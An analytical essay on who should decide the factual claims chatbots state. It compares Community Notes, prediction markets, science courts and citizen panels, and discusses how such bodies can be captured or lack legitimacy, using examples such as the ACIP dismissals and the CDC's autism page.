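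But agreement between opponents isn't the same as truth. If one side rejects a true note, the program treats it just like a false note that only the other side likes. A note saying that vaccines do not cause autism could fail for this reason. A false note could also pass if both sides believe it.

The Community Notes that X shows are mostly accurate. In 2024 a team led by researchers at the University of California, San Diego, checked 205 notes about Covid vaccines and judged about 97% entirely accurate. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined 1.76 million notes written up to March 2025 and found that more than 90% had never been shown to the public. Those that were shown took an average of about 14 days to appear in 2025, down from over 100 in 2022. A few very late notes may have raised that average, but most people who see a post see it in its first hours.

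A chatbot company could tolerate the delay, since people ask about vaccines and the minimum wage every year. Missing notes are a bigger problem, because if the company treated every claim without an approved note as open, its model would describe many settled claims as disputed. It could safely use approved notes as one sign that a claim is settled, as long as it concluded nothing from their absence. Where the two sides' ratings split, a panel could examine the evidence, which raters don't have to do.

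### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 70 cents, traders as a group think the event has roughly a 70% chance. Someone who knows better can make money by trading, which moves the price towards the right answer. In 2015 the economist Anna Dreber and colleagues reported on markets in which researchers bet on whether psychology experiments would give the same result when repeated. The markets correctly predicted the results of 71% of the studies, compared with 58% for a survey of the traders beforehand.

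That worked because someone then repeated the experiments. A market needs an event that settles the bet, a date, and a person or rule to declare the result. The origin of SARS-CoV-2 has none of these. Traders could bet on whether the WHO will announce by 2030 that the virus came from a laboratory, but the price would mostly reflect how likely new evidence is to appear. If traders thought a laboratory escape had a 30% chance of being the origin, and that proof of one had a 1 in 20 chance of emerging by then, a contract paying $1 would be worth 1.5 cents. A chatbot that treated this price as the probability of an escape would understate the traders' estimate by a factor of 20.

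Two people who disagree can settle a bet by appointing judges instead of waiting for proof. In 2024 the company Rootclaim, which had argued that the Covid-19 virus escaped from a laboratory, lost a $100,000 bet on the question after a long online debate. Both judges, a microbiologist and an applied mathematician, decided for an animal origin. The debate resembled a private science court, and anyone who had bet on its outcome would have been predicting the judges' opinion.

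A prediction market on the minimum wage could pay out based on a future study of one state's increase. But whoever wrote the contract would have to choose the study's method, which is part of what economists dispute. On nuclear power, traders could forecast accidents but not decide how much risk is acceptable. Traders also don't represent the public, and a rich trader can temporarily move the price of a thinly traded contract.

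Markets might still help decide which claims a panel should hear. Suppose a company has 1,000 contested claims and can afford ten panels. It could let people bet on what a panel would conclude about each claim, then pick ten claims at random, hold panels on them, pay out those bets and refund the rest. Traders would have a reason to consider every claim, because any of them might be picked. The company would get a cheap forecast for the 990 claims that no panel heard, though traders who expected panels to make a particular mistake would profit by predicting it.

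## How could such a body be captured, and what makes that harder?

If chatbots repeated a body's verdicts, one favourable verdict could change the answers that millions of people get. Companies, governments and campaigners would all have reasons to want control of it, and they would not need to bribe anyone. Somebody has to choose the claims, word them, pick the members, brief them, run the meetings and pay for it all. Whoever controls even one of these jobs may be able to steer the verdict. The three kinds of body share out the jobs differently:

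| Job | Science court | Consensus conference | Large mini-public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the claim | The organisers or their funder | The organisers | Usually the government or company that commissions it |
| Wording it | The two sides, who challenge each other's statements | The panel, within a topic the organisers set | Usually whoever commissions it |
| Choosing members | The organisers pick scientists | The organisers pick from applicants | A lottery among volunteers |
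| Witnesses and briefing | Each side brings its own | A planning committee makes a list and the panel picks from it | The organisers |
| Running the meetings | A referee | Permanent staff | Often a hired contractor |

### Choosing and wording the claim

A campaign can gain even from a hearing it loses, because putting a settled claim on the agenda suggests that it is still open to dispute. The losing side can also ask for another hearing a year later. An AI company might be tempted to keep an awkward claim off the agenda. None of the three formats protects well against either tactic, because someone else chooses the topic before the judges or citizens arrive. Organisers could let the public nominate claims and draw some of them by lot, although campaigns are good at collecting nominations.

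Wording is easier to protect from slant. In a science court, the opposing side would challenge a slanted statement before the hearing began. A consensus panel can write its own questions, but members of a large mini-public usually have to answer the question they are given.

The CDC's new page on autism shows how much wording can affect the impression a true statement gives. The agency used to say that studies had not found a link with vaccines, and now it says that studies have not ruled one out. Both statements are true, but the new one sounds like a warning.

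A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC, told Good Morning America that the update was meant "to reflect gold standard, evidence-based science". Rudy (2025), in *CDC quietly changes vaccine and autism stance after years of controversy*, reported for Fox News that the agency also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link. Paediatricians disagreed strongly. NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) quotes Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, as saying that more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people showed no link.

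A safeguard against this change failed. During his confirmation, Kennedy promised Senator Bill Cassidy that he would not remove the CDC's language rejecting a link, according to Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link*. The old heading therefore stayed, with an asterisk, above text that contradicts it. An AI company that promised to keep a panel's exact words could evade its promise in the same way, by having its model follow them with a sentence that casts doubt on them.

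Nobody seems to have published a test of whether chatbots' answers changed when the page did. Researchers could still approximate this test by giving a model the archived page in some conversations and the new page in others, and asking in both whether vaccines cause autism. This would measure how readily the model follows an agency that contradicts most of the studies. It would not show what chatbots told users in November 2025, because the chatbots may also have found other pages.

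### Replacing the members

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a group of outside experts, has advised the US government on vaccines since 1964. Federal law requires insurers to cover the vaccines it recommends. On 9 June 2025, Kennedy's department removed all 17 members.

HHS (2025) presented the removal as a way to end the committee's capture. Kennedy said the committee would no longer be a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas". The department also objected that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, so the new government could not have chosen a majority until 2028. Critics thought Kennedy was capturing the committee himself. The head of the American Public Health Association called the dismissals a "coup", according to Epocrates, a reference service for doctors.

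The announcement named no member with a conflict of interest and no recommendation that a company had improperly obtained, though industry influence on such committees is a reasonable worry. The complaint about 2028 is better founded. Members normally serve for up to four years, so with evenly staggered terms about four seats would have come up each year, instead of 13 in one year. But Kennedy could dismiss members early, and staggered terms protect a committee from a sudden takeover only if nobody can do that.

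The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, the federal judge Brian Murphy ruled that they would probably win under a law requiring advisory committees to be fairly balanced. His order is attached to the government's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026). Murphy wrote that selecting members had historically taken about two years. Kennedy's department announced its first replacements two days after the dismissals, and even if it started looking earlier, it spent less than four months on the search. By Murphy's most generous count, only six of the 15 people then on the committee had meaningful experience with vaccines. He suspended 13 of the appointments, which left too few members to vote.

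Woodward and Zorn argue that an appointment to an advisory committee has no legal effect of its own, so a court cannot review it. They also say that Murphy in effect checked the members' credentials himself, and that other judges could now do the same to advisory committees across the government. This is a fair warning about any outside check on membership, since whoever does the checking may be biased too. An appeals court heard the case on 6 October 2026. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the court's chief judge criticised Murphy for not explaining why blocking the appointees was justified. The committee had not met since the March ruling.

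A rule about members' expertise gives little protection against capture if the person it is supposed to restrain can rewrite it. Murphy relied partly on ACIP's charter, which sets out the expertise its members need. Three weeks after he ruled, Kennedy changed the charter's membership criteria, according to Law360's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v. Kennedy et al*.

The judges of a science court would be just as exposed to capture as ACIP's members, because someone would have to appoint them. The staff who choose a consensus panel have less obvious power, but they could favour applicants who seem likely to share their views. If a citizen panel is chosen by lottery, no minister can name a majority of its members, but a campaign can still try to fill the pool of volunteers with its supporters.

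### How many planted volunteers would it take?

Suppose a campaign plants 35% of the volunteers for a panel, and these people will vote its way whatever they hear. If the organisers draw 15 volunteers at random, the campaign gets a majority about 11% of the time. If they draw 150, it gets one less than once in 10,000 draws.

If the panel's verdict must be unanimous, a campaign that plants volunteers needs only one of them on the panel to block it. If 5% of the volunteers are plants, a randomly drawn panel of 15 will include at least one about 54% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

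| Planted share of volunteers | Majority on a panel of 15 | Majority on a panel of 150 | At least one blocker on a panel of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | almost never | almost never | 54% |
| 20% | 0.4% | almost never | 96% |
| 35% | 11% | less than 0.01% | 99.8% |
| 60% | 79% | 99% | almost always |

A larger panel is therefore much safer if it decides by majority, as long as planted volunteers are a minority of the pool. But if decisions must be unanimous, a larger panel is easier to block, because one planted member is enough. A panel of 150 would almost certainly include one even if only 5% of the volunteers were planted.

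Few people accept an invitation to join a panel, so a campaign with few supporters could still supply a large share of the volunteers. If every supporter accepts but only 3% of other people do, supporters who make up 1.6% of the population will be about 35% of the volunteers. To be 5% of the volunteers, they need to be only about one person in 600.

A campaign can also capture a panel without planting a majority of its members if the others disagree among themselves. In the earlier jury-theorem example, a panel of 15 whose members each had a 60% chance of being right was right about 79% of the time. If three of the 15 are planted and vote for the wrong answer, eight of the other 12 have to be right, which happens only about 44% of the time. On a panel of 150 with the same proportion planted, the figure drops to about 26%. The larger panel does worse because the average member, counting the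 planted ones, is right only 48% of the time.

These figures assume a simple random draw, without the quotas that can make some volunteers almost certain of a seat.

### Capturing the briefing instead

A campaign that controls what the panel reads and hears can capture it without planting any members. If a slanted briefing leaves each member more likely to be wrong than right, a panel of 150 will be even less reliable than a panel of 15. Misleading 150 people takes hardly more work than misleading 15, because they all read the same booklet. Requiring full agreement doesn't help either, since people who have heard the same false claim can easily agree on it. Oregon's casino panel agreed on a false claim, apparently without anyone trying to deceive it.

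A 2025 US report on climate science is an example of a one-sided briefing. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked five researchers known for doubting mainstream conclusions about climate change to review the science. They argued, among other things, that warming seemed likely to do less economic damage than people commonly believe. The Energy Department published their report on 29 July, and the Environmental Protection Agency cited it in a proposal to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public.

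Wright said he chose the five for their rigour and honesty, wanted a more open debate and did not control their conclusions. More than 85 climate scientists replied with a review of over 400 pages, accusing the group of cherry-picking evidence and misrepresenting studies. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August under the same law on advisory committees that Murphy later applied to ACIP. Wright dissolved the group in September. On 30 January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law, but by then the report had been public for six months. When the environment agency withdrew its finding in February, it relied mainly on legal arguments.

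Even if Wright had no say in the report's wording, he could predict roughly what these five would write. The group resembled one side of a science court with no opponent. The public could comment only after the department had released the report, whereas in a science court the critics would have seen each statement before the judges did.

A consensus conference would have been more vulnerable. If its planning committee had chosen the report as introductory reading, the panel would have spent a weekend learning the subject from it. Panel members could have questioned other experts later, but only those on the committee's list. A large mini-public has the same weakness, and its members often have less say over which witnesses they hear. They may also assume that the organisers have already checked the briefing booklet.

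Smaller changes to a briefing attract less attention. ACIP's working groups review the evidence and present it to the full committee. The medical associations that sued had taken part in these groups until the government ended their participation. After that, even a balanced committee would have heard from fewer of the doctors who give vaccines.

### Staff, money and ignoring the verdict

A body's secretariat sets the timetable, summarises the discussion and often writes the first draft of the verdict. It can bias the outcome by giving a witness the last slot on a Friday or leaving a doubt out of a summary. The two opposing sides in a science court would watch for this, but members of a citizen panel may not know what a fair timetable looks like. A contractor hired to run one mini-public also has a reason to please the sponsor, who may commission the next. If staff use a company's AI model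 to summarise evidence about that company's own answers, the model could also influence the verdict without anyone intending it.

Funders rarely need to interfere with a particular verdict, because they can stop paying for a body that annoys them. The Danish Board of Technology lost its public grant even though a parliamentary committee had praised its independence. A science court could be cheap enough for a foundation to fund for years. Large mini-publics need a lot of money each time, so funders have more chances to refuse. Even if no funder refuses, the organisers may avoid claims that would upset the people they are about to ask for money.

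Finally, officials can bypass the body after it has given its verdict. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children. By then Kennedy had chosen ACIP's members, but most of the changes bypassed the committee and came from the heads of three other health agencies. Murphy found no explanation for this in the record except a memorandum from the president. He suspended the new schedule, and the government did not appeal that part of his order.

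The government's lawyers had claimed very wide discretion in this case. At a hearing, Murphy asked whether a court could review the decision if the CDC adopted a policy of sponsoring "measles lunches" where people went to catch the disease. The lawyer said it could not, and Murphy disagreed.

The same thing could happen to all three kinds of body, since they normally cannot make anyone follow their verdicts. A company would not need to capture a panel it could quietly ignore. But if the company had to follow every verdict, outsiders would have much more to gain from capturing the panel. The best compromise is probably to let the company reject a verdict if it publishes the rejection and its reasons. That would not protect the company from a regulator, which might use something like the FTC's proposed statement on suppressed accuracy to argue that the panel was wrong.

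### Defences and their costs

The cheapest defence against planted volunteers may be to make it easier for everyone else to accept an invitation. If pay, childcare and time off work raised everyone else's acceptance rate from 3% to 30%, a campaign whose supporters made up 1.6% of the population would account for about 5% of the volunteers instead of 35%. This would cost much more per member, but it would also make the panel more representative. The defence works only if organisers invite people at random, because anyone can answer an open advertisement.

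Drawing the panel late leaves less time for outsiders to influence its members. Assos and colleagues note that months often pass between the draw and the first meeting, which gives a lobbyist time to find members and befriend or threaten them. Organisers could instead ask all the volunteers to keep the dates free and draw the names a few days beforehand, but they would then have to pay many people who never serve. Short notice is also hardest on people who cannot easily rearrange work or childcare, and these people already drop out more often. A late draw would not keep out planted volunteers, who are already in the pool.

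To protect the briefing, opposing sides could choose the witnesses together. Each could name some, reject a few of the other's, and write a reply to every page of the briefing. This would give a citizen panel the main strength of the science court. But a side that expects to lose can refuse to agree on anything, which is the problem that ended Minnesota's science court. The organisers would need to set a deadline, after which a neutral person would choose the remaining witnesses. On vaccines and autism, equal numbers of witnesses would also exaggerate the disagreement among researchers. The panel should at least hear how many specialists hold each view, and hear from witnesses neither side picked.

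An endowment is the most secure kind of funding, since nobody has to renew it, but a foundation that spends 4% of its endowment each year would need $250 million to spend $10 million a year. AI companies could contribute in proportion to their revenue, with no right to withdraw their money if they disliked a verdict. But nobody could cut off the money if the foundation's own board became biased, so the rules for replacing the board would matter more than the money.

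Voting and publishing dissents, as suggested earlier for consensus conferences, would also keep planted members from blocking a decision. Campaigners will quote the dissent and might present one vote out of 150 as proof of a scandal. Publishing members' names would expose them to pressure, so the organisers should leave the names out.

Evans and colleagues suggest having several bodies that evaluate truthfulness, which would make it harder for one actor to control what counts as true. They also point out that with more bodies it becomes more likely that some group captures at least one of them. Suppose each body has a 20% chance of capture, independently of the others:

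| Arrangement | Chance that a captured body decides the answer |
|---|---|
| One body | 20% |
| Three bodies, and the company follows the majority | 10% |
| Three bodies, and the company may follow any captured one | 49% |

Rival bodies therefore help only if the company commits in advance to a rule for combining their verdicts. Otherwise it can choose whichever verdict it likes. The figures are also optimistic, because a government that can replace the members of one body can probably replace the members of three. Spreading the bodies over several countries would make their failures more independent, but it would also create more disagreement about whose citizens should decide. Evans and colleagues also consider decentralised systems modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets, which have no small group of members to replace and whose participants may be hard to identify.

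Verdicts could also expire, say after five years, to limit the damage a captured panel could do. A body with 1,000 verdicts in force would then have to renew 200 a year, and each renewal would be a new opportunity for capture. If one hearing in ten went wrong, a claim heard five times would have a 41% chance of at least one bad verdict, though each bad verdict would last only five years. The body could save money by checking in writing whether important new evidence had appeared and holding a full hearing only if it had, but opponents would then try to influence whoever did the checking.

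### When an honest body freezes a mistake

A body can do harm even if nobody captures it. In 1980 most doctors thought that stress and stomach acid caused ulcers, and that bacteria could not survive in the stomach for long. An honest, fairly briefed panel would have agreed. Over the next few years, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found that a bacterium caused most stomach ulcers. Many doctors resisted the idea, and a consensus panel at the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics for infected ulcer patients until 1994. If chatbots had existed in 1980 and followed a panel from that year, they would have told patients, medical students and perhaps the reviewers of Marshall's papers that he was wrong.

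Evans and colleagues call this kind of problem ossification and regard it as a serious threat, alongside political capture. The two can combine. If politically chosen judges make a bad ruling, later judges may treat it as a precedent. The body may also rely on AI systems it has certified as truthful, and their agreement with the old ruling would look like independent support. Something similar could happen in a citizen panel if its members had all learned about the subject from chatbots that repeated the previous verdict.

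The ACIP case shows that a defence against capture can also leave a body unable to act. When Murphy suspended the 13 appointments, he stopped members he considered unqualified from voting, but he also left the committee with too few members to add, change or withdraw a recommendation for any vaccine. Woodward and Zorn gave the example of a new mRNA flu vaccine, which the committee could not add to the schedule even if regulators licensed it. The older childhood schedule remained in force, as the medical groups wanted, but the committee could not have responded to a newly discovered side effect.

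Evans and colleagues recommend that such a body base its judgements on outside evidence instead of precedent, and revise them when the evidence changes. They would also let an AI system disagree with the body if it warned the user that the body would probably consider its statement false. In 1980, a chatbot with that freedom could have mentioned bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers. But a company could also train its model to dissent whenever a verdict was bad for business, so an outsider would need to check which verdicts the model contradicted and how often.

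## What would give a verdict on facts legitimacy?

A body can be honest, accurate and safe from capture and still have no right to decide what a chatbot tells millions of people. Having that right is also different from being believed. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority* points out that some African Americans distrusted the experts who recommended Covid vaccines because medical institutions had excluded Black people and experimented on them. The experts were right about the vaccines, but the distrust was reasonable. Conversely, many people believe a popular conspiracy theorist even though he has done nothing to deserve it.

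The same essay describes how social media companies use outside authorities to justify their decisions. During the pandemic they turned to the World Health Organization, and Facebook set up an Oversight Board of outside experts. A chatbot company could use a panel in the same way. But an outside authority mostly persuades people who already trust it. A WHO label, for example, may look like propaganda to people who don't trust Western medicine.

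### Experts or citizens?

The case for experts is that people who have studied a question for years are more likely to get it right. A vote can't change whether vaccines cause autism, and a parent who asks a chatbot about it presumably wants the right answer.

The case for involving citizens starts from the size of the chatbots' audience. If most of a country gets its facts from a few models, whoever decides what those models state as fact can influence how people vote and whether they vaccinate their children. Democracies normally expect anyone with that much power to have the consent of the people affected. Knowing the right answer doesn't replace that consent, just as a surgeon who knows more than her patient still needs permission to operate.

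Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the citizens' case as it applies to a model's values, such as whether an AI assistant should agree to order meat. Reasonable people disagree about values, and nobody can be certain which are correct, or even that any are. A company therefore can't justify imposing its values by showing that they are right. Steingrüber and Baum call this a "justificatory gap". Giving everyone affected a say might fill it with a political justification. They think the most promising version of this argument is about coercion, and that its defenders have to show four things:

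- A model's rules can coerce its users.
- Such coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic procedure would justify it.
- Leaving the rules to experts could not prevent or justify it.

They find difficulties with all four and end up favouring a mixture of expert judgement and public participation.

### Do these arguments work for facts?

When a fact is settled, the evidence is enough to justify stating it. A company can point to the studies, for example, to justify saying that vaccines do not cause autism. The evidence can't justify a definite answer to an open question, and a vote shouldn't be used instead. If nobody knows where SARS-CoV-2 came from, the model should say so, whatever the majority would prefer. Citizens have a better claim to decide how strong the evidence must be before a model states something as fact, because that is a choice about risk.

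The coercion argument is also weaker for facts. A parent who reads that vaccines do not cause autism remains free to disbelieve it. A model comes closer to coercion if it refuses to write a leaflet claiming that vaccines cause autism. Even then, Steingrüber and Baum would say the user is not coerced if he can easily write the leaflet himself or use another model. They compare this to a supermarket that sells only vegan food, which coerces nobody as long as there are other shops. The comparison would not hold for a school that made every pupil use one chatbot.

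But a chatbot can have great power over people without coercing them. A parent who refuses a vaccine for their child because of a false answer has chosen freely, and the child may still get sick. This gives users a strong claim to accurate answers and to a way of challenging wrong ones, but it's less clear that they have a claim to vote on the answers.

Some people defend democratic methods by arguing that they produce better results. One version of the argument is that people know best what is good for them. A restaurant owner may know best how they would respond to a higher minimum wage, but parents have no special knowledge of what causes autism. Another version relies on Condorcet's theorem about majorities, which suits facts better than values because it assumes that a right answer exists. But experts can vote too, as Steingrüber and Baum point out. If 15 experts are each right 80% of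 the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right more than 99% of the time. It would take about 170 citizens who are each right 60% of the time to do as well.

Requiring everyone's consent to each claim would also leave very little in the baseline. Steingrüber and Baum worry that people with different values could agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator". Applied to facts, the same requirement would prevent a chatbot from saying that vaccines do not cause autism, because some users would object. People could more realistically consent to a procedure for deciding claims, but somebody would have to design it first.

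### How can people judge experts without sharing their knowledge?

If experts are to decide, everyone else needs some way to tell which of them deserve trust. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't follow the technical evidence. The philosopher listed five signs the novice could use. They work fairly well on vaccines and autism:

| Sign | Vaccines and autism |
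|---|---|
| How well each expert answers the other's arguments | Researchers have tested several proposed explanations for a link. Campaigners have often moved on to a new one. |
| Whether other experts agree | The WHO's committee and the American Academy of Pediatrics find no link. |
| Credentials and ratings by other experts | Kennedy, the most powerful doubter, is a lawyer. |
| Interests and biases | Vaccine makers pay for some research. Lawyers suing them have also paid for some. |
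| Past record | A prediction about mercury in vaccines failed. |

A novice can use the first sign without knowing who is right. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, the first probably knows the subject better. Goldman warns against judging experts by how quickly or smoothly they reply, since a witness can be coached to do that.

Counting experts is less straightforward, because some of them may only be repeating others. Suppose an expert, X, endorses 80% of true claims of a certain kind and 20% of false ones. A second expert, Y, then endorses the same claim, H. By the rule for combining evidence that Goldman uses, the odds that H is true are:

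odds after hearing both = odds before × P(X endorses, if H is true) / P(X endorses, if H is false) × P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)

A novice who starts at even odds should be 80% confident after hearing X, because the first fraction is 0.8/0.2, or 4. If Y agrees with X, is equally reliable and makes mistakes independently, the second fraction is also 4 and confidence rises to 94%. If Y agrees with whatever X says, the second fraction is 1 and confidence stays at 80%, even after hearing a hundred more people who do the same. Y's agreement raises confidence as long as Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong, even if Y isn't completely independent.

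Separate studies by different teams are therefore much stronger evidence than a hundred websites repeating one doctor's theory. Likewise, if ten medical associations endorse a statement without checking the evidence, their endorsements add little support beyond the word of whoever wrote it.

The doubters' best argument is about conflicts of interest. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A parent is sensible to distrust company-funded vaccine research, and should ask whether independent studies agree with it. But the doubters' side has had conflicts of interest too. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published the paper that started the MMR vaccine scare, without disclosing that lawyers preparing a case against the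 vaccine's makers were paying him. In 2010 the journal retracted the paper and Britain's medical regulator struck him off the medical register.

A novice can check an expert's past record once everyone can see the answers. Goldman's example is an eclipse, which only an astronomer can predict but anyone can see on the day. The vaccine dispute has had a similar test. Some campaigners blamed autism on thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury. Manufacturers had removed it from nearly all routine childhood vaccines in the United States by 2001, but autism diagnoses kept rising. This test was less conclusive than an eclipse because doctors were also diagnosing autism more readily, which could have hidden a small fall in actual cases.

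Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, turned similar signs into a checklist for anyone with a high-school education and access to the web. It ranks speakers from laypeople, up through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and leaders in the field. It marks down people who take money from interested parties, pick only the data that suit them or avoid peer review. It also marks down "dialogic irrationality", which means repeating a claim after someone has refuted it, without answering the refutation. Anderson imagines a man who says that no fossils show one species turning into another. When a palaeontologist lists a series of whale ancestors, he repeats his claim, and even a listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that he hasn't answered.

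Anderson advises people to suspend judgement until the great majority of trustworthy experts agree, then to accept the consensus even if a few scientists dissent. A reader who followed this advice would accept that vaccines do not cause autism and suspend judgement on much of the minimum-wage debate. Anderson tried the checklist on climate change, using a Google search and the Wikipedia articles it led to, and found enough information to identify the consensus. Many Americans still rejected that consensus, which Anderson blamed on irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings clash with their values.

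The checklist has become harder to use since 2011. It counts reports by leaders in a field as evidence of consensus, and many people would reasonably put the CDC's website in that category. People also increasingly ask chatbots which experts to trust, but a chatbot's answer can't validate the baseline used to check its own claims. Another objection is that a novice may not be able to read some of the signs, such as whether a scientist has picked only the convenient data.

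A citizen panel can help with that last problem because its members have several days and can ask one expert about another's figures. People outside the panel could apply the signs to its work if the organisers published what the witnesses said and who funded them.

### Should citizens be able to challenge the experts?

In *Critical Elitism* (2017), the political theorist Alfred Moore argues that experts' greater knowledge gives them some authority in a democracy, but that citizens should be able to challenge them. Experts can inform public decisions and expose politicians who ignore the facts.

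Moore also warns that experts who join a consensus may still have doubts. They may go along with a group's conclusion for practical reasons, as long as the group gave the objections a fair hearing. This is sensible when a government needs advice quickly, but a chatbot that relied only on the agreed statement would overstate how sure the experts were.

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* extends Moore's argument to "knowledge intermediaries", the journalists, podcasters, campaign groups and others who pass information from researchers to the public. Most citizens can't judge researchers' methods as other researchers can, so they rely on intermediaries they trust. The paper argues that these intermediaries should challenge one another in public, with AI as only one voice among them. It also points out that using AI to police misinformation is circular, because to know that the AI is reliable, its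 designers must already have a reliable way to find out which claims are false.

This is a good argument against letting AI systems delete or hide disputed posts, the paper's main target. It is weaker against a factual baseline, because a chatbot that says vaccines do not cause autism doesn't stop anyone from replying. The circularity is also less serious than it looks, because designers can test a system on old disputes that later evidence has settled, much as Goldman's novice checks predictions.

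The paper acknowledges a "symmetry problem" in which bad intermediaries can copy whatever good ones do to win trust. It concludes that there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart, and that open argument is safer than pretending there is. This seems too pessimistic about vaccines. A dishonest website can copy a newspaper's layout and tone, but it can't easily acquire a record of correct predictions.

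### Does a panel ask everyone else to defer blindly?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that a mini-public with the power to decide would make democracy worse, because everyone else would have to obey people they have no control over. In an assembly of 150, the members may change their minds after hearing the evidence, but everyone outside has to accept the result without having heard any of it.

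In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) calls deference "politically blind" if a person has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made herself after considering the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers in this way. Lafont objects when people have no reason to think the decision-makers share their interests, values and aims. She does not object to people relying on others for technical knowledge, so someone who knows nothing about sewage can leave it to a councillor who shares her priorities.

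Her objection is strong on nuclear power, where a panel might conclude that the risk is acceptable because its members happen to worry less about accidents than other people do. It is much weaker on whether vaccines cause autism, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. If the briefing was sound, an outsider has good reason to think she would have reached the same finding.

But this defence creates another problem for citizen panels, because it isn't obvious why citizens should answer purely factual questions at all. Lafont says that in scientific discussions it can make sense to leave the question to those with the best credentials and to ignore long-disproved views. The best reply is that citizens can do a smaller but useful job than deciding what is true, which is to check whether the experts have answered their critics, disclosed their interests and kept their own values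 out of the findings.

Lafont's critics have tried other replies. Robert Goodin imagines a citizen who defers to majorities because of a mathematical proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives her what she wants more often than other rules would. Lafont agrees that this deference isn't blind, since the citizen has a reason to expect decisions she would support. Jane Mansbridge thinks people can defer to a body without doing so blindly if they authorised it and can withdraw their permission. Lafont answers that citizens who put a dictator in charge would not be living in a democracy merely because they could remove him later. Similarly, a chatbot user's freedom to cancel her subscription gives her no control over the model's answers in the meantime.

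Lafont would rather use mini-publics to inform public debate than to settle it. A chatbot could partly follow this approach by letting users see a panel's reasons and its vote. It could still state a well-supported finding plainly and link to the reasons.

### Do people accept decisions that go against them?

Most people are happy with a procedure that gives them what they wanted, so researchers test procedures on those who lose. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, did this with 1,309 people in Ireland, where citizens' assemblies are well known. Participants said whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, then read about an imaginary decision on it that always went against them. A third read about a decision made without an assembly, a third about one that followed an assembly's recommendation, and a third about one that overturned the recommendation.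 Either parliament or a referendum made the final decision.

Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result. The first two rows show the difference an assembly made, compared with having none:

| Feature of the process | Change in fairness | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly whose recommendation prevailed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
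| Assembly whose recommendation lost | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

Overturning the assembly halved the gain in fairness and removed any clear gain in acceptance, but it did not make people less accepting than if there had been no assembly. The gains came from people with little trust in politicians, while an assembly made no difference to those with high trust.

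That is a warning to an AI company that plans to consult a panel and then do as it likes. Governments often do this. Germann and colleagues cite an analysis that found the French government rejected 53% of its climate convention's proposals and weakened or changed another 37%. If a company rejected that many verdicts, its panel would probably not help it much with the people who disagreed.

Because every participant lost, however, the assembly had always disagreed with them when it prevailed and agreed with them when it was overruled. The experiment therefore can't separate annoyance at seeing the assembly overruled from annoyance at losing after fellow citizens had taken one's side. The participants whom the assembly disagreed with are the more interesting group for a panel on facts, because they still became more willing to accept the result. Many participants hadn't read closely, and 40%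 couldn't recall the final decision afterwards, but the results were similar among those who remembered everything.

Political scientists call this willingness to accept a defeat "losers' consent". Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tried to increase it by showing people who was on the other side. They recruited 181 Americans online to vote on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage, and again told everyone that they had lost. Some participants first saw a chart of other people's likely views and could listen to clips of those people describing their lives. Others had earlier been interviewed by an AI for 45 minutes, some did both, and the rest did neither.

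The chart raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect, among people who had not done the interview, but by only about 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people feel more invested, so losing bothered them more. The chart also seemed to make people more willing to go along with the decisions, though that result was less certain. The chart did not measurably change their support for the proposals.

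The researchers chose who appeared on the chart so that the crowd seemed to oppose whatever the participant wanted. Participants therefore came to trust a staged result. This was reasonable in an experiment, but it shows that a good presentation can make people trust a verdict that doesn't deserve it. A company could use the same kind of chart to win acceptance for a false claim.

Both experiments were about policies, and people can comply with a policy they disagree with. Someone who loses a vote on basic income can pay the new tax while still thinking it a mistake. But a person who is sure that vaccines cause autism can't choose to stop believing it because a panel was fair. At most, a fair procedure can persuade him that chatbots may reasonably state the panel's finding, and perhaps persuade him to read the panel's reasons.

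The Oregon experiments come closer, since voters who read a panel's page had more accurate beliefs than those who didn't. But they compared different groups of voters, so they can't show how many people gave up a firmly held belief. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by asking people what they believe about vaccines and autism, then showing them the same finding attributed to a citizen panel, a group of scientists or an AI company. They could then measure whether people changed their minds and whether they thought a chatbot should state the finding as fact.

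### Would competing models be better?

Perhaps no single body should decide. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that if several differently aligned AIs are always available, users can avoid one whose rules they reject, and nobody is coerced. If this idea were applied to facts, each company would set and publish its own baseline, for example by listing its model's answers on a few hundred contested claims. Users could compare the lists and choose a model.

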